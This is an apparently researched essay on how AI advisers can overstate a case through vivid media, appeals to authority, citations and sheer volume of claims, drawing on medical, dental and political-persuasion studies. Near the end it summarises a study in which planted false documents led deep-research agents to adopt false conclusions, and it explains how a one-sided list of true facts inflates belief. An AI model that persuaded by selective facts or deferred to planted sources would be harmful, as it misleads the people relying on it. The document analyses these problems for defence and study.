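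An accurate animation can also distort judgment. Hindsight bias is the tendency to think, once an outcome is known, that it was easy to predict. The University of Illinois News Bureau's *Computer animations used in court colored by bias, researchers say* reports that Neal Roese and colleagues measured this bias in 117 students. The students saw reconstructions of real highway accidents, including one in which a car pulled out to pass an 18-wheeler and hit an oncoming truck. Some saw the whole sequence, while others saw a version that stopped before the crash. All the students then estimated how likely the various outcomes had been, and those who had seen the ending had to answer as if they hadn't.

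The students who knew about the crash thought it had been more predictable than the other students did, whether they had watched an animation or read a text with diagrams. But this bias was twice as large with the animation. Roese and colleagues also point out that an animation gives viewers far more information than the drivers had. Both clips showed the road from above, a view no driver gets. A motorist who asks an AI adviser whether to sue the other driver would face the same problem if the adviser played her a reconstruction. Even if every frame were correct, she might conclude too readily that the other driver should have seen the crash coming.

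Norris showed people an animated collision between two cars from one of three positions. When the camera faced the first car, 92% of participants blamed that car, compared with 43% when it was overhead and 34% when it was inside a car. The accident was the same each time, so the camera angle had a likelihood ratio of 1 and should have changed nothing. This is the clearest demonstration of excess persuasion in the courtroom research, because the three groups could not all have assigned the right degree of blame. People's estimates of the cars' speed did not differ significantly between the views, so the angle seems to have affected some judgments more than others.

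Courtroom animations can help people follow the evidence, or they can show things the evidence hasn't established. In the trial over the 1985 crash of Delta Flight 191, the US Justice Department showed the court a 45-minute animation that combined the aircraft's movements with recordings from the cockpit and the control tower. Norris notes that the judge referred to its impact when he ruled for the defence. The recordings were already evidence, and the animation let the judge follow the instructions and the aircraft's movements together. In the Italian trial over the murder of Meredith Kercher, jurors watched animated figures of the three defendants attack her, intercut with photographs of her wounds. The wounds were established fact, but the animators had filled in who did what. Italy's highest court cleared two of the three, Amanda Knox and Raffaele Sollecito, in 2015.

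### When a synthetic presenter is less convincing

An AI adviser can generate a presenter with a face and voice to deliver its recommendation as easily as it can generate an animation. Wegmann, Stevnsborg and colleagues (2026) found in *Is Seeing Believing?* that adding a presenter can reduce credibility, even though it seems to make the presentation more vivid.

Researchers filmed an actor explaining how viruses such as measles and Zika work, in a video of about seven and a half minutes. They made three more versions with the same script: one with a synthetic face, one with a synthetic voice and one with both. Each of 365 Americans watched one version. On a seven-point scale, viewers rated the credibility of the real recording at 6.18 on average and the fully synthetic one at 5.64. This difference (a d of about 0.5) is larger than the average benefit of vividness in Blondé and Girandola's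 analysis, and in the opposite direction. Replacing only the face or only the voice did not significantly lower credibility.

Viewers learned the same amount from every version of the accurate lesson, probably because the narration contained all the facts and the synthetic voice was easy to understand. But those who watched the synthetic version believed the lesson a little less and found the presenter less vivid. Evidently, moving and talking are not enough to make a synthetic presenter vivid.

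Suspicion seems to have made the video less credible. Of those who saw the fully synthetic version, 54% thought that someone had digitally altered the video, compared with 14% of those who saw the real one. Across all versions, people who suspected an alteration gave lower credibility ratings. Visible flaws alone can also lower credibility. In an earlier experiment in the series, Wegmann and colleagues laid a faint, drifting copy of the picture over a real recording, and its credibility fell from 6.2 to 5.8.

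The synthetic face and voice came from 2023 tools, which produced a small, low-resolution face that the researchers pasted into the original footage. Current generators leave far fewer flaws, so the penalty may have shrunk for viewers who don't know that the presenter is synthetic, though better graphics may not help with those who do. The experiment used a single video on an uncontroversial subject, and the presenter made no recommendation. Still, the result suggests that an adviser with good evidence could lose some of its audience by adding an unconvincing face.

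### Personal forecasts for knee patients

Medicine has produced some of the better trials of personalised presentation, because clinics can follow patients after they decide. Knee replacement is a suitable case because many patients benefit, but about one in five see no meaningful improvement, and exercise or weight loss is a reasonable alternative for some.

Researchers at the University of Texas at Austin tested an AI decision aid for patients with advanced arthritis of the knee. They called it a "digital twin" in their second trial, but it is a forecasting program and does not imitate a person as simulated survey respondents do. Its developers trained it on the records of more than 700,000 people who had knee replacements. It uses a patient's age, weight, pain, other illnesses and several further details to estimate the chances of improvement and of complications. Given one patient who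 improved and one who did not, it correctly assigns the first a higher chance of improvement 77% of the time.

*Comparison of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Patient Decision Aid vs Educational Material* (Jayakumar, Moore and colleagues, 2021) reports a trial that randomly assigned 145 patients, 129 of whom were in the final analysis. The control group received educational material about arthritis and its treatments. The other group also received a set of questions about their preferences and a personal report, which the surgeon went through with them. *Shared decision making using digital twins in knee osteoarthritis care* (Jayakumar, Rathouz and colleagues, 2025) reports the same comparison with 201 patients and a longer follow-up.

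| | 2021 trial: full aid | 2021 trial: education only | 2025 trial: full aid | 2025 trial: education only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision quality (0 to 100) | 68.9 | 48.8 | 84.4 | 71.4 |
| Had a knee replacement | 23% | 12% | 25% | 15% |

The decisions appear to have been better in both trials. In the second, patients with the full aid also felt less conflict about the decision, regretted it less six to nine months later, and more often received the treatment they had said they wanted (91% compared with 76%).

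But the decision-quality score measures the consultation. It covers whether the patient had a choice, how much the surgeon discussed the pros and cons, and whether anyone asked what she preferred. A surgeon could do all of this well and still leave her with an inflated idea of her chances. The questionnaire has a separate part that tests knowledge, but Jayakumar and colleagues left it out of the 2025 trial, partly because its questions focused on surgery and partly to spare patients a long test. Neither trial reports how closely patients' expectations matched the forecasts, a comparison needed to detect any excess persuasion.

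The surgery figures deserve more attention than they received in the trial reports. Neither trial found a statistically significant difference in surgery rates (p = 0.11 in each), and the 2025 paper describes the rates as similar. Across both trials, though, 41 of 170 patients with the full aid had surgery (24%), compared with 22 of 160 without it (14%). If the aid had no effect on surgery, a gap that large would arise by chance only about once in 50 times. This is a simple calculation on two trials from the same clinic, so it is only a reason to run a larger trial.

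Even if the aid does lead to more operations, that could be a good result. Patients who would benefit from surgery may have been holding back, and the lower regret is some evidence of this. The tool may also be biased, however. Everyone in its training data had surgery, so it can predict how a patient is likely to do after a knee replacement but not after a year of physiotherapy. Patients therefore see a personal forecast for surgery but only general information about the other options, which makes surgery more vivid.

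The 2025 trial found a surprisingly large difference in how patients rated their knees. At six to nine months, the average rating was 69.5 out of 100 for patients with the full aid and 47.0 for the others. Extra surgery cannot explain this 22.5-point gap. If ten more patients in every hundred had an operation and each gained as much as 40 points, the group's average would rise by only 4 points. Jayakumar and colleagues suggest that the aid made patients more engaged and more likely to stick to their treatment. But patients knew which group they were in, which may have influenced their ratings and accounted for some of the gap.

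Making a presentation more immersive does not necessarily teach people more. *Shared decision making using augmented reality* (2026) describes a trial with 60 patients at three European hospitals who were considering surgery to correct the position of the jaw. Half learned about the surgery from 3D models on an ordinary monitor, and half in augmented reality, which places the models in the room in front of the viewer. The two groups did not differ significantly in what they learned, and the monitor group was more satisfied. According to *Measuring patient satisfaction with education using extended reality in orthognathic surgery*, which describes the consultations, the models showed a demonstration patient with the same type of jaw problem rather than the patients' own faces.

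Both groups saw 3D models, so the trial tested immersion, not whether the models themselves were useful. Earlier research suggests they are. *Application of the augmented reality tool VSI holomedicine for improved patient education*, a report on a similar trial before sinus surgery, cites several studies in which 3D models improved patients' understanding. *Uses of augmented reality in surgical consent and patient education* found only eight published evaluations of augmented reality, three of which were randomised comparisons with standard consent.

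### Coloured X-rays at the dentist

Dental software is a harder case, because the same presentation serves a commercial interest and benefits patients. Most people cannot read a dental X-ray. AI programs now colour in suspected decay and bone loss and add measurements in millimetres, and the dentist can show the patient the result. Paganini (2025) writes in *AI for Dental Patient Education* that practices using one such program, Overjet, report a 25% increase in the share of patients who accept recommended treatment. Paganini is Overjet's head of marketing, and the figure comes from the company's own survey.

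Suppose the figure is right, and that it means a rise from 40 patients in 100 to 50. Of 100 patients whose dentist recommends treatment, say that 80 need it and 20 do not. Two practices could then report the same success:

| | Accept before the coloured images | Accept afterwards, practice A | Accept afterwards, practice B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 patients who need treatment | 32 | 42 | 32 |
| 20 patients who do not | 8 | 8 | 18 |
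| Total | 40 | 50 | 50 |

The advertised number is 25% for both practice A, where ten people finally understood a real problem they had been neglecting, and practice B, where ten people agreed to have healthy teeth drilled.

Paganini also reports that 85% of patients say they would feel more confident in a diagnosis they could see, and that 72% say they would be more likely to accept treatment. Collins and colleagues learned to distrust such answers because people overrate how much vivid material sways them. Another selling point is that the software applies the same standard to every image, which makes it consistent but not necessarily accurate.

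The accuracy of the coloured patches matters more. In *Impact of artificial intelligence assistance on diagnosing periapical radiolucencies* (2025), Pul, Tichy and colleagues tested a different program, dentalXrai Pro. Thirty dentists looked for dark spots around the tips of tooth roots, which can be a sign of infection. Each examined 50 X-rays, about half of them with the AI's markings, and the researchers checked the answers against detailed 3D scans.

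With the AI, dentists wrongly reported a spot on 2.0% of healthy teeth, compared with 4.3% without it. As a result, 69% of the spots they reported were real, up from 49%. They also recommended invasive treatment less often, in 26.8% of cases instead of 29.0%, although this difference could be due to chance. A patient whose dentist uses such a program might therefore face fewer false alarms, and would have better reason to accept what the dentist recommends.

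Overall, the AI did not help dentists find more of the real spots, and they missed over half of them with or without it. Its effect depended on experience. Dentists with ten years' practice or less found 49% of the spots with the AI and 44% without it. Those with more than 15 years' practice found 41% with it and 51% without it, though there were only seven of them. One of the trial's authors co-founded the company behind the software.

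The trial tested what dentists see, whereas a patient sees an orange patch on her own tooth. In earlier tests on other images, the software caught 65% of these spots and wrongly flagged 13% of healthy cases, which gives a patch a likelihood ratio of 65/13, or 5. About 8.5% of the teeth in the trial had a spot. If the earlier rates applied to them, a patch would raise the chance of a spot from 8.5% to about 32%. The bright colour on her own X-ray probably makes a spot seem much more certain than that. When dentists working with the AI reported a spot, it was real 69% of the time, so she has good reason to ask whether her dentist also sees a spot there.

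These figures also may not apply to other programs or other diseases. Pul and colleagues contrast their result with an earlier trial on tooth decay by Mertens and colleagues, in which AI led dentists to plan more invasive treatment. Decay software tends to find more cases, and some of the extra cases will be false alarms or early decay that could have waited. Overjet marks decay among other things. A dental practice could learn whether it resembles practice A or practice B by having a second dentist re-examine a sample of the patients who were offered treatment, without seeing the coloured images or knowing who had accepted.

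## When an appeal to expert authority is evidence

The AI adviser also told the back-surgery patient that leading surgeons favour the operation. This is an appeal to authority, which supports a claim by citing who holds it or where it appeared. The patient cannot run a clinical trial or read her own MRI scan, and if she believed only what she could check, she would know very little about medicine or much else. She has to rely on some appeals to authority, even though logic textbooks have often listed them among the fallacies.

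### Why an expert's word counts

A surgeon's recommendation can be evidence in the same way as a study. Suppose a surgeon recommends an operation to 80% of the patients it would help and 20% of those it would not. Her recommendation has a likelihood ratio of 4, which would raise a patient's estimate that the operation would help from 30% to about 63%. A more famous surgeon might recommend the operation to every patient he sees. His recommendation has a likelihood ratio of 1, so the patient's estimate would stay at 30%.

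Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, defines an expert as someone who knows a substantial body of truths about a subject, many more than most people do, and can use them to answer new questions. He distinguishes this from a reputation for expertise, which a person can have without the knowledge. The patient learns only about the surgeons' reputation from the phrase "leading surgeons."

Philosophers disagree about how much a listener must know about a speaker before trusting him. Goldman describes one view on which a layperson's trust in experts is always blind, and another on which anyone's plain assertion gives a listener some reason to believe it. He leaves that dispute open, but shows that facts about the speaker can settle a particular case. In his example, someone resting in a parked car with her eyes closed hears a man describe the passing traffic, and reasonably believes him. She no longer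 has good reason to believe him once she opens her eyes and sees that he is wearing a blindfold.

A patient can rely on a doctor without losing her autonomy. According to *Deferring to Expertise whilst Maintaining Autonomy*, people treat someone as an authority when they judge that the person's way of forming beliefs on a subject is better than their own. The patient makes that judgement herself and can withdraw it.

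In *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, Mizrahi doubts that expert opinion is good evidence. He cites evidence that experts' judgements under uncertainty are not significantly more likely to be true than those of novices, and that experts have much the same biases. This is a good reason to distrust experts who rarely find out whether they were right, but not weather forecasters, who find out every day. Surgeons are in between, because they see how their own patients recover but may never hear what happened to those who chose physiotherapy.

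### Questions for one expert, and for two

*The Devil is in the Framework* gives the basic form of the argument: a source is an expert in a subject and asserts a claim within that subject, so the claim is true. Anyone who accepts this conclusion should be ready to drop it if a premise turns out to be weak. The philosopher Douglas Walton, in *Media Argumentation*, lists six questions for testing such an argument. The patient could put all six to an adviser that names a surgeon who favours the operation.

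| Walton's question, in brief | What the patient could ask |
|---|---|
| How credible is the source as an expert? | How often has he done this operation, and how did the patients do? |
| Is the source an expert in the right field? | Does he operate on spines or on knees? |
| What did the source say that implies the claim? | Did he recommend surgery for her condition, or for a more serious one? |
| Is the source personally reliable? | Does the maker of the implant pay him? |
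| Do other experts agree? | What do other spinal surgeons recommend? |
| Does the claim rest on evidence? | Which trials or records is he relying on? |

The third question is especially important when an AI adviser relays the expert's opinion to the patient, because the adviser may have paraphrased the surgeon loosely or made the statement up. In *On a Razor's Edge*, Walton (2014) showed how to build arguments from expert opinion, and the questions used to test them, into formal models for computers. An adviser could therefore, in principle, check its sources against these questions before quoting them.

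Goldman deals with a harder case, in which two experts disagree and the novice cannot judge the dispute herself. He describes five kinds of evidence she might use: the arguments each expert gives, how many other experts agree with each, how qualified judges rate the two (including through degrees and certificates), the two experts' interests and biases, and their track records.

If one surgeon recommends an operation and another recommends physiotherapy, the patient may not follow the technical arguments, but she can still notice that one of them answers objections while the other repeats himself. This is weaker evidence when the adviser is an AI, since a language model can write a fluent reply to almost any objection, good or bad. A track record is usually better evidence. Goldman points out that a novice can often verify a prediction she could never have made, such as an astronomer's prediction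 of when an eclipse will occur.

The other kinds of evidence often require some expertise to use. A certificate means little to a patient who does not know what the surgeon had to do to get it. An AI adviser can be very useful in drawing on experts to help the patient judge, by finding the surgeon's complication rate, explaining the certificate or reporting who paid for his research. Few patients would manage this alone in an afternoon.

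### Authority with evidence, and authority in its place

Suppose the adviser tells the patient that the surgeon who led a large trial recommends the operation for people with her condition. It adds that in the trial, 55 in 100 patients who had surgery could walk without pain a year later, compared with 40 in 100 who had physiotherapy, and gives her the paper. Or suppose it tells her only that a world-leading surgeon recommends the operation, so she needn't worry about the details.

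Both versions cite the same expert. The first also includes a comparison that she or her own doctor can examine, and his name adds some support because he knows the trial well and might have noticed a flaw in it. The second offers only his word. That might still deserve weight, but she cannot tell how much from the phrase "world-leading", and the adviser has discouraged her from finding out.

*Strengthening Critical Health Literacy for Health Information Appraisal* has a similar example: "This person is right about COVID-19 because they are a doctor." Being a doctor is evidence of general health knowledge, but a dermatologist may know little about how a virus spreads.

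People do not always notice when advice lacks reasons. In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) gave 663 people in Britain an everyday moral problem. In one version, someone has promised to sell a laptop to an uncle for $200 and then learns it would sell for $300 online. Participants marked what the seller should do on a 100-point scale, and an AI adviser then recommended the selfish option. Some participants received sensible reasons for the recommendation. Others received only a restatement of the problem, and this moved them about 7 points toward the selfish option. The sensible reasons did not move people significantly further.

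A third group got absurd reasons, for example that laptops might become sentient and feel underappreciated at $200. This group moved about 7 points the other way. Landes and colleagues conclude that people follow such advice when it seems good enough and check only for obvious signs that something is wrong.

That result seems to conflict with the experiments by Jones and colleagues, in which a conversation full of arguments persuaded far more people than a single line stating the answer. The results may differ because participants could learn more from some reasons than from others. An argument about a probability puzzle can show someone a step she had missed, but the "good" reasons in the laptop problem, such as $300 being more than $200, contained little that participants could not have thought of themselves.

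### Ten surgeons and one study

An adviser can make an appeal to authority sound much stronger by adding that many experts agree. Walton's fifth question encourages this, because it covers whether other experts agree but not how they reached their opinions.

The study the adviser showed the patient had a result that would occur 60% of the time if the operation helps and 30% of the time if it doesn't. Suppose that surgeons know nothing else about her case, and that each reads the study's result correctly nine times in ten. A surgeon endorses the operation if he thinks the result was favourable. If the operation helps, the probability that he endorses it is

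0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58

and if it does not help, the probability is

0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.34

So one endorsement has a likelihood ratio of 0.58/0.34, or about 1.7, which is a little below the study's ratio of 2 because the surgeon may have misread the study. If a second surgeon reads the same study and also endorses the operation, the combined ratio rises to 1.96. Eight more endorsements bring it to 2.00, and a thousand more could not raise it further, because they can only confirm that the study's result was favourable.

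If each of the ten had read a different study of the same quality, their endorsements would be independent and the ratios would multiply.

| Who endorses the operation | Combined likelihood ratio | Chance that it helps, starting from 30% |
|---|---|---|
| One surgeon | 1.7 | 42% |
| Ten surgeons who read the same study | 2.0 | 46% |
| Ten surgeons who each read a different study | about 209 | 99% |

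In either case, the adviser could truthfully tell the patient that ten surgeons endorse the operation. If she has already read the study, endorsements from the ten who read the same study should barely change her mind.

Most experts' opinions are only partly independent of one another. Doctors, for example, read the same journals but also see their own patients, and some would notice a badly run trial. An honest report of a consensus would therefore say how many separate bodies of data support it.

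Goldman makes the general point with the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he tells them. If a follower would agree with the guru whether he was right or wrong, her agreement has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it adds no evidence, however many such followers there are. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, replies that the principle behind this argument is not true in general. The principle does seem too strong for a follower who chose her guide carefully. If a nurse has watched six surgeons for years and follows the one whose patients do best, her agreement gives the patient some evidence of that surgeon's reliability, even if she has never read the study.

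Copies of an AI model are closer to the guru's followers. Suppose a model answers 80% of yes-or-no questions of some kind correctly, and flaws in its training cause all its errors. Ten copies have the same training, so they fail on the same questions. When all ten agree, the ratio is 80/20, or 4, the same as for one copy. If ten independent advisers of the same accuracy agreed, the ratio would be 4 to the tenth power, which is more than a million.

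Asking the same model several times still helps catch random slips. Consulting a model from another company is probably better, though companies train their models on much of the same text, so their errors may overlap too. If a "panel" of AI specialists is one model under ten job titles, the patient has good reason to count it as one opinion.

### How AI advisers invoke authority

An expert named or a paper cited by an AI adviser is evidence if it exists and supports the claim. The patient can check this, at least in principle, or pass the reference to someone better able to judge it.

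An AI adviser's credentials are harder to interpret. A company might describe its adviser as an AI nurse, or as a model trained on medical data. A human nurse's title shows that she passed exams, completed supervised practice, and can lose her licence, whereas an AI system's title may show only what its developer chose to call it. Some laws now restrict AI systems from implying that they hold a professional licence. Published results from testing the system on patients like the one asking would be a much better credential.

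An adviser can also write like an expert, using technical terms and the layout of a specialist's letter. In a person, this style is some evidence of expertise because it usually takes years of training to acquire. A language model can produce it just as easily whether its content is right or wrong, so the style alone should have a likelihood ratio close to 1. Researchers have built benchmarks to detect such cues in text.

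Some people trust advice because it comes from a machine, assuming that a computer's output is objective or precise. Researchers call this the "machine heuristic." Other people distrust advice because a machine produced it. Neither habit is a good substitute for knowing how often the particular machine is right on the kind of question being asked.

### What citations do to trust

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people each asked a chatbot ten questions of their choice and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. GPT-4 wrote the answers, which came with no citations, one citation or five. Participants could hover over a citation to see its web address. Some participants got citations to pages that matched the answer, while others got citations to random pages that had come up for other people's questions.

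People trusted answers with citations more than answers without them, but they trusted five citations no more than one. They trusted random citations less than matching ones. It is less clear whether random citations raised trust at all. Ding and colleagues report that they did, but the one direct comparison they describe covers only answers whose random citations someone had checked. Those answers had an average trust rating of 7.55, compared with 7.73 for answers without citations, a difference small enough to be chance.

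The number of citations also had a small effect, accounting for less than 1% of the variation in ratings (calculated from the published test statistics). The test treated each person's ten ratings as if they came from ten different people, which makes the result look more certain than it is.

Even the matching citations were weaker evidence than they appeared. The researchers' website added them after the chatbot had written its answer, by searching Google for the answer and attaching the results. Such a search can find pages on the right topic even when the answer is wrong, so readers would have needed to open a page to learn much from it. They hovered over a citation in only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had any, or just under 10%. People who did so tended to trust the answer less, but the experiment cannot show whether checking lowered their trust or they checked because they already had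 doubts.

A citation can raise trust even when nobody looks it up. This can be reasonable, because an adviser that gives false references risks being caught. But this reasoning fails if nobody ever checks the adviser's references, or if the adviser loses nothing when it is caught.

### Whether it matters who seems to be speaking

Experimenters can test the effect of a source by giving everyone the same text under different labels. Teigen, Madsen and colleagues (2024) did this with 199 people in Britain in *Persuasiveness of arguments with AI-source labels*. GPT-4 wrote all the texts, one of which recommended an imaginary stomach drug called Celunova, while others dealt with finance and politics. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how likely a fictional person was to follow the advice.

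| Label on the text | Health | Finance | Politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 56 | 50 | 55 |
| AI trained for the subject | 57 | 55 | 62 |
| Average UK citizen | 71 | 63 | 66 |
| Human expert | 77 | 69 | 73 |

Human experts scored significantly higher than either kind of AI in all three subjects. In health, so did the average citizen. But adding expertise to a label made no significant difference for either humans or AIs. With roughly 50 people per label, the experiment could easily have missed a small benefit. Still, a doctor's opinion on a stomach drug should count for much more than a random citizen's.

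PsyPost's *People trust human nurses more than AI* describes a similar result for medical advice. People trusted a human nurse most, and they trusted a source labeled "AI nurse" no more than one labeled ChatGPT.

Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, tested whether an AI changes people's beliefs by a different amount when they think it is an expert. The 955 participants in this preregistered study each described a conspiracy theory or another poorly supported belief, then discussed it with GPT-4o, which argued against it with facts. Some thought they were talking to an AI and others to an "expert". Confidence fell by about 10 points out of 100 for conspiracy theories and 5 for other beliefs, with no significant difference between the two groups.

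Boissin and colleagues never said that the expert was human. When participants in that group later wrote about the conversation, 45% clearly described a person and 21% suspected an AI. The result was the same when the researchers excluded those who suspected an AI.

These findings are easier to reconcile if we separate how people rate a source from how far it changes their minds. Teigen and colleagues asked participants to guess how somebody else would react. People are poor at such guesses, as Collins and colleagues found with vivid messages. In another experiment by Landes and colleagues, 189 people read advice on moral problems from either ChatGPT or a philosopher with a PhD. They rated the philosopher as more reliable, but his advice persuaded them no more than ChatGPT's.

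The amount of evidence in the message probably matters too. Someone who reads a short recommendation of an unknown drug has little to go on except its source, while someone who has just discussed detailed evidence about a belief she knows well can judge some of that evidence herself. A careful person would also give the label more weight in the first case.

*Artificial Influence?* (Goel et al., 2025) tested AI and human persuasion on 1,690 Americans who held at least one false or unsupported belief. Tech Policy Press' *Can ChatGPT Change Your Mind?* reports that believing the source was a human expert increased belief change, but believing it was ChatGPT did not.

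*Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026) followed nearly the same procedure as Boissin and colleagues, but with conspiracy theories about COVID-19. Confidence in the theories fell by about 13 points when people thought they were talking to a human and by 7 when they knew it was an AI, although the researchers had expected the AI label to work better. The supposed humans were a communication student, a journalist and a trainee social worker, so medical expertise cannot explain their advantage. Participants saw the human as more neutral, which may partly explain it.

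Ballot and colleagues suggest that people are warier of AI when their health is involved and had become warier of chatbots in general by the time of the experiment. Neither experiment tested these explanations. Some of the gap may also come from the analysis, which left out 87 people who doubted that their partner was human and kept about 180 who did not. If people who disliked the conversation were quicker to suspect a machine, removing them would make the human label look more effective. The excluded people had similar beliefs at the start, but that does not rule out this bias.

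Together, these experiments provide more evidence that people prefer human advisers than that they respond to expertise. In a further experiment by Landes and colleagues, with 490 people, an AI adviser's record also had little effect on how persuasive it was. One version of the adviser gave useful answers during a practice stage, while another answered a question about lazy teammates by suggesting daily interpretive dance and potted plants. Participants rated the second version far lower, but when both then gave the same sensible moral advice, they were equally persuasive. Judging advice on its merits is reasonable, but people who cannot do so need to consider the adviser's record.

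### When the adviser trusts the wrong source

AI advisers also have to decide which sources to believe, and a citation can mislead them. Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar (2026), in *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, tested seven models on true and false claims about general knowledge, science, law and medicine. Each claim came with a real citation, an invented one or none. Averaged over true and false claims, citations of either kind made every model less accurate.

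The worst results came from true claims with invented citations. GPT 5.4 mini was wrong about 18% of true claims without a citation and 37% of those with an invented one. For DeepSeek V3.2, the figures were 13% and 16%. Khurana and colleagues describe this as a failure of reasoning under the pressure of authority, but a model that simply deferred to the citations should have been right more often, because they supported true claims.

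Invented citations led three models, including GPT 5.4 mini, to make fewer errors on false claims but more on true ones. A more likely explanation for this pattern is that a citation made these models more likely to reject any claim it accompanied. Three other models made more errors on both kinds of claim when citations were added. The prestige of the cited journal had no consistent effect on any of the seven models, none of which is among today's most capable.

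Deference is clearer in systems that search the web, read what they find and write a long report. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested such agents on 100 research tasks. For each task, a model wrote documents supporting a false conclusion, and the researchers slipped these among the agent's search results. They varied how authoritative the supposed institution was and whether the document looked like a research paper, news article, blog or social media post.

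Without the false documents, none of the reports adopted the false conclusion. With documents from high-authority institutions, 61% of reports adopted it, compared with 46% when the institutions had low authority. These are averages over six combinations of software and language model. The documents' appearance mattered more than the institution, since 61% of reports adopted the conclusion from documents styled as papers and 38% from those styled as posts. Google's Gemini Deep Research, tested separately, was much more sensitive to the institution, adopting the conclusion in 54% of reports when the institution had high authority and 8% when it had low authority.

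It makes sense for an agent to give more weight to a respected institution. But the agents were wrong to accept the name without confirming that the institution had published the document or that other evidence supported it. Their underlying models could have checked this. When Zhu and colleagues asked the same three models, and two others, to check each document with a search engine, all five judged it misleading. The agents apparently did not check carefully enough during a long research task, especially near the end. When the false documents arrived just before the agent wrote its report, 86% of reports adopted their conclusion, compared with 41% when the documents arrived before the research began.

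One false document misled the six combinations in 55% of reports, and five documents raised this only to 58%. Gemini responded more to repetition, adopting the conclusion in 27% of reports after one document and 54% after three, although the documents were all versions of the same invented claim.

A reader of such a report sees a confident conclusion and a respectable source. She might ask a second agent to confirm the conclusion, but if it finds the same document, its agreement adds little evidence, just as a second surgeon's agreement adds little when both surgeons have read the same study.

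Zhu and colleagues tried two remedies on one of the systems, which had adopted the false conclusion in 60% to 76% of its reports, depending on the model. Telling it to verify important claims as it worked reduced this to between 37% and 57%. Having a second agent check each claim in the finished report reduced it to between 20% and 58%. For one model, using both remedies worked slightly worse than using either alone, perhaps because the checking agent searched the same contaminated pool of documents and found the false ones again.

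## How the amount, tone and tailoring of information persuade

An AI adviser can overstate a case by offering more arguments than anyone could weigh, wording them persuasively, or connecting each one to the listener's own life. The largest experiments on these methods concern politics, and in them the amount of information has the largest effect on persuasion.

### AI against debaters and canvassers

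*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations. In most of them, a participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. Nobody told participants whether the persuader was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

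The human persuaders included ordinary online workers, the best performers from a persuasion tournament among 1,154 such workers, 19 professional canvassers, and 56 debaters who had each reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the topics, had three weeks' notice and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

Compared with the control group, the ordinary workers moved people 4.7 points toward the position they argued for, the canvassers 6.9, the tournament winners 7.2 and the debaters 8.3. The AI systems moved them about 13.9 points. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking with an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking with a human persuader, depending on the group.

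Hackenburg and colleagues then tried to close the gap in two ways. They gave 43 of the debaters about eight hours with a coaching tool. Debaters could use it to practise against the AI and to see what the AI would have written at any point in their own past conversations. Separately, they limited the AI to messages about as long as a debater's and made it take about as long as a debater to reply.

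| Persuader | Words per reply | Seconds before replying | Checkable claims per conversation | Points moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debaters | 54 | 95 | about 3 | 8.3 |
| Coached debaters | 59 | 110 | about 5 | 9.7 |
| AI at human speed and length | 55 | 92 | about 12 | about 9.7 |
| AI without limits | 294 | under 1 | about 37 | about 13.9 |

(The debaters' claim counts are calculated from the reported increase after coaching, which was 1.6 claims or 54%.)

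Once limited, the AI lost all of its advantage over the coached debaters. The limits mainly affected how informative it seemed. Participants' ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned each fell by about 12 points on a 100-point scale, while their ratings of how well it understood them fell by about 7.

Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of checkable factual claims in a conversation (claim density) accounted for 89% of the variation in how persuasive they were (R² = 0.89), while the number of accurate claims accounted for only 75%.

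But claim density cannot be the whole explanation. The limited AI made more than twice as many claims as the coached debaters and was no more persuasive, so the debaters must have made more persuasive claims or persuaded people in other ways. The limits also changed the length and speed of the AI's messages. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of words. In *Just the Facts*, brief replies worked about as well as longer ones, which also suggests that length alone matters little.

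The AI also outperformed human canvassers when participants made a small real decision. In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. They increased the average gift by about 7 pence over the control group, while the AI increased it by about 21 pence. The researchers had told the AI to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves.

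Most of the effect on political attitudes later wore off. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again 5 to 10 months after their conversations. Among those who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The effect on donations was undetectable after about four and a half months. This fading suggests that one conversation matters most when a decision follows soon after, as when a patient books an operation the same afternoon. People also forget good reasons, so the fading does not show that the original change was excessive.

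### Why a longer list persuades

Hackenburg and colleagues give three possible reasons why making more claims is more persuasive, but they cannot tell from their data which are correct. Each claim may add a little to the case. A longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that a particular person finds convincing. Or people may treat the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong.

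Adding up claims is how Bayes' rule works, provided that the claims are true, independent and fairly chosen. An adviser that argues for one side does not choose fairly. Suppose there are 20 independent facts about the back-surgery patient's operation. Ten of them favour it, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.3, and ten count against it equally strongly. All 20 together cancel out, so her estimate should stay at 30%. But if the adviser tells her only the ten favourable facts and she treats them as the whole of the evidence, she will multiply her odds by

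1.3¹⁰ ≈ 13.8

and reach about 86%. Every fact was true, and she made no mistake in combining them. Her mistake was to overlook how the adviser chose them. If it could have found ten favourable facts whether or not the operation works, the fact that it produced such a list has a likelihood ratio of 1.

Some people judge a case by the number of arguments for it. A long list of arguments from a human debater is some evidence of a good case. It is weaker evidence from a language model, which can produce such a list for almost any position as easily as it can write like an expert.

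### More claims and more false ones

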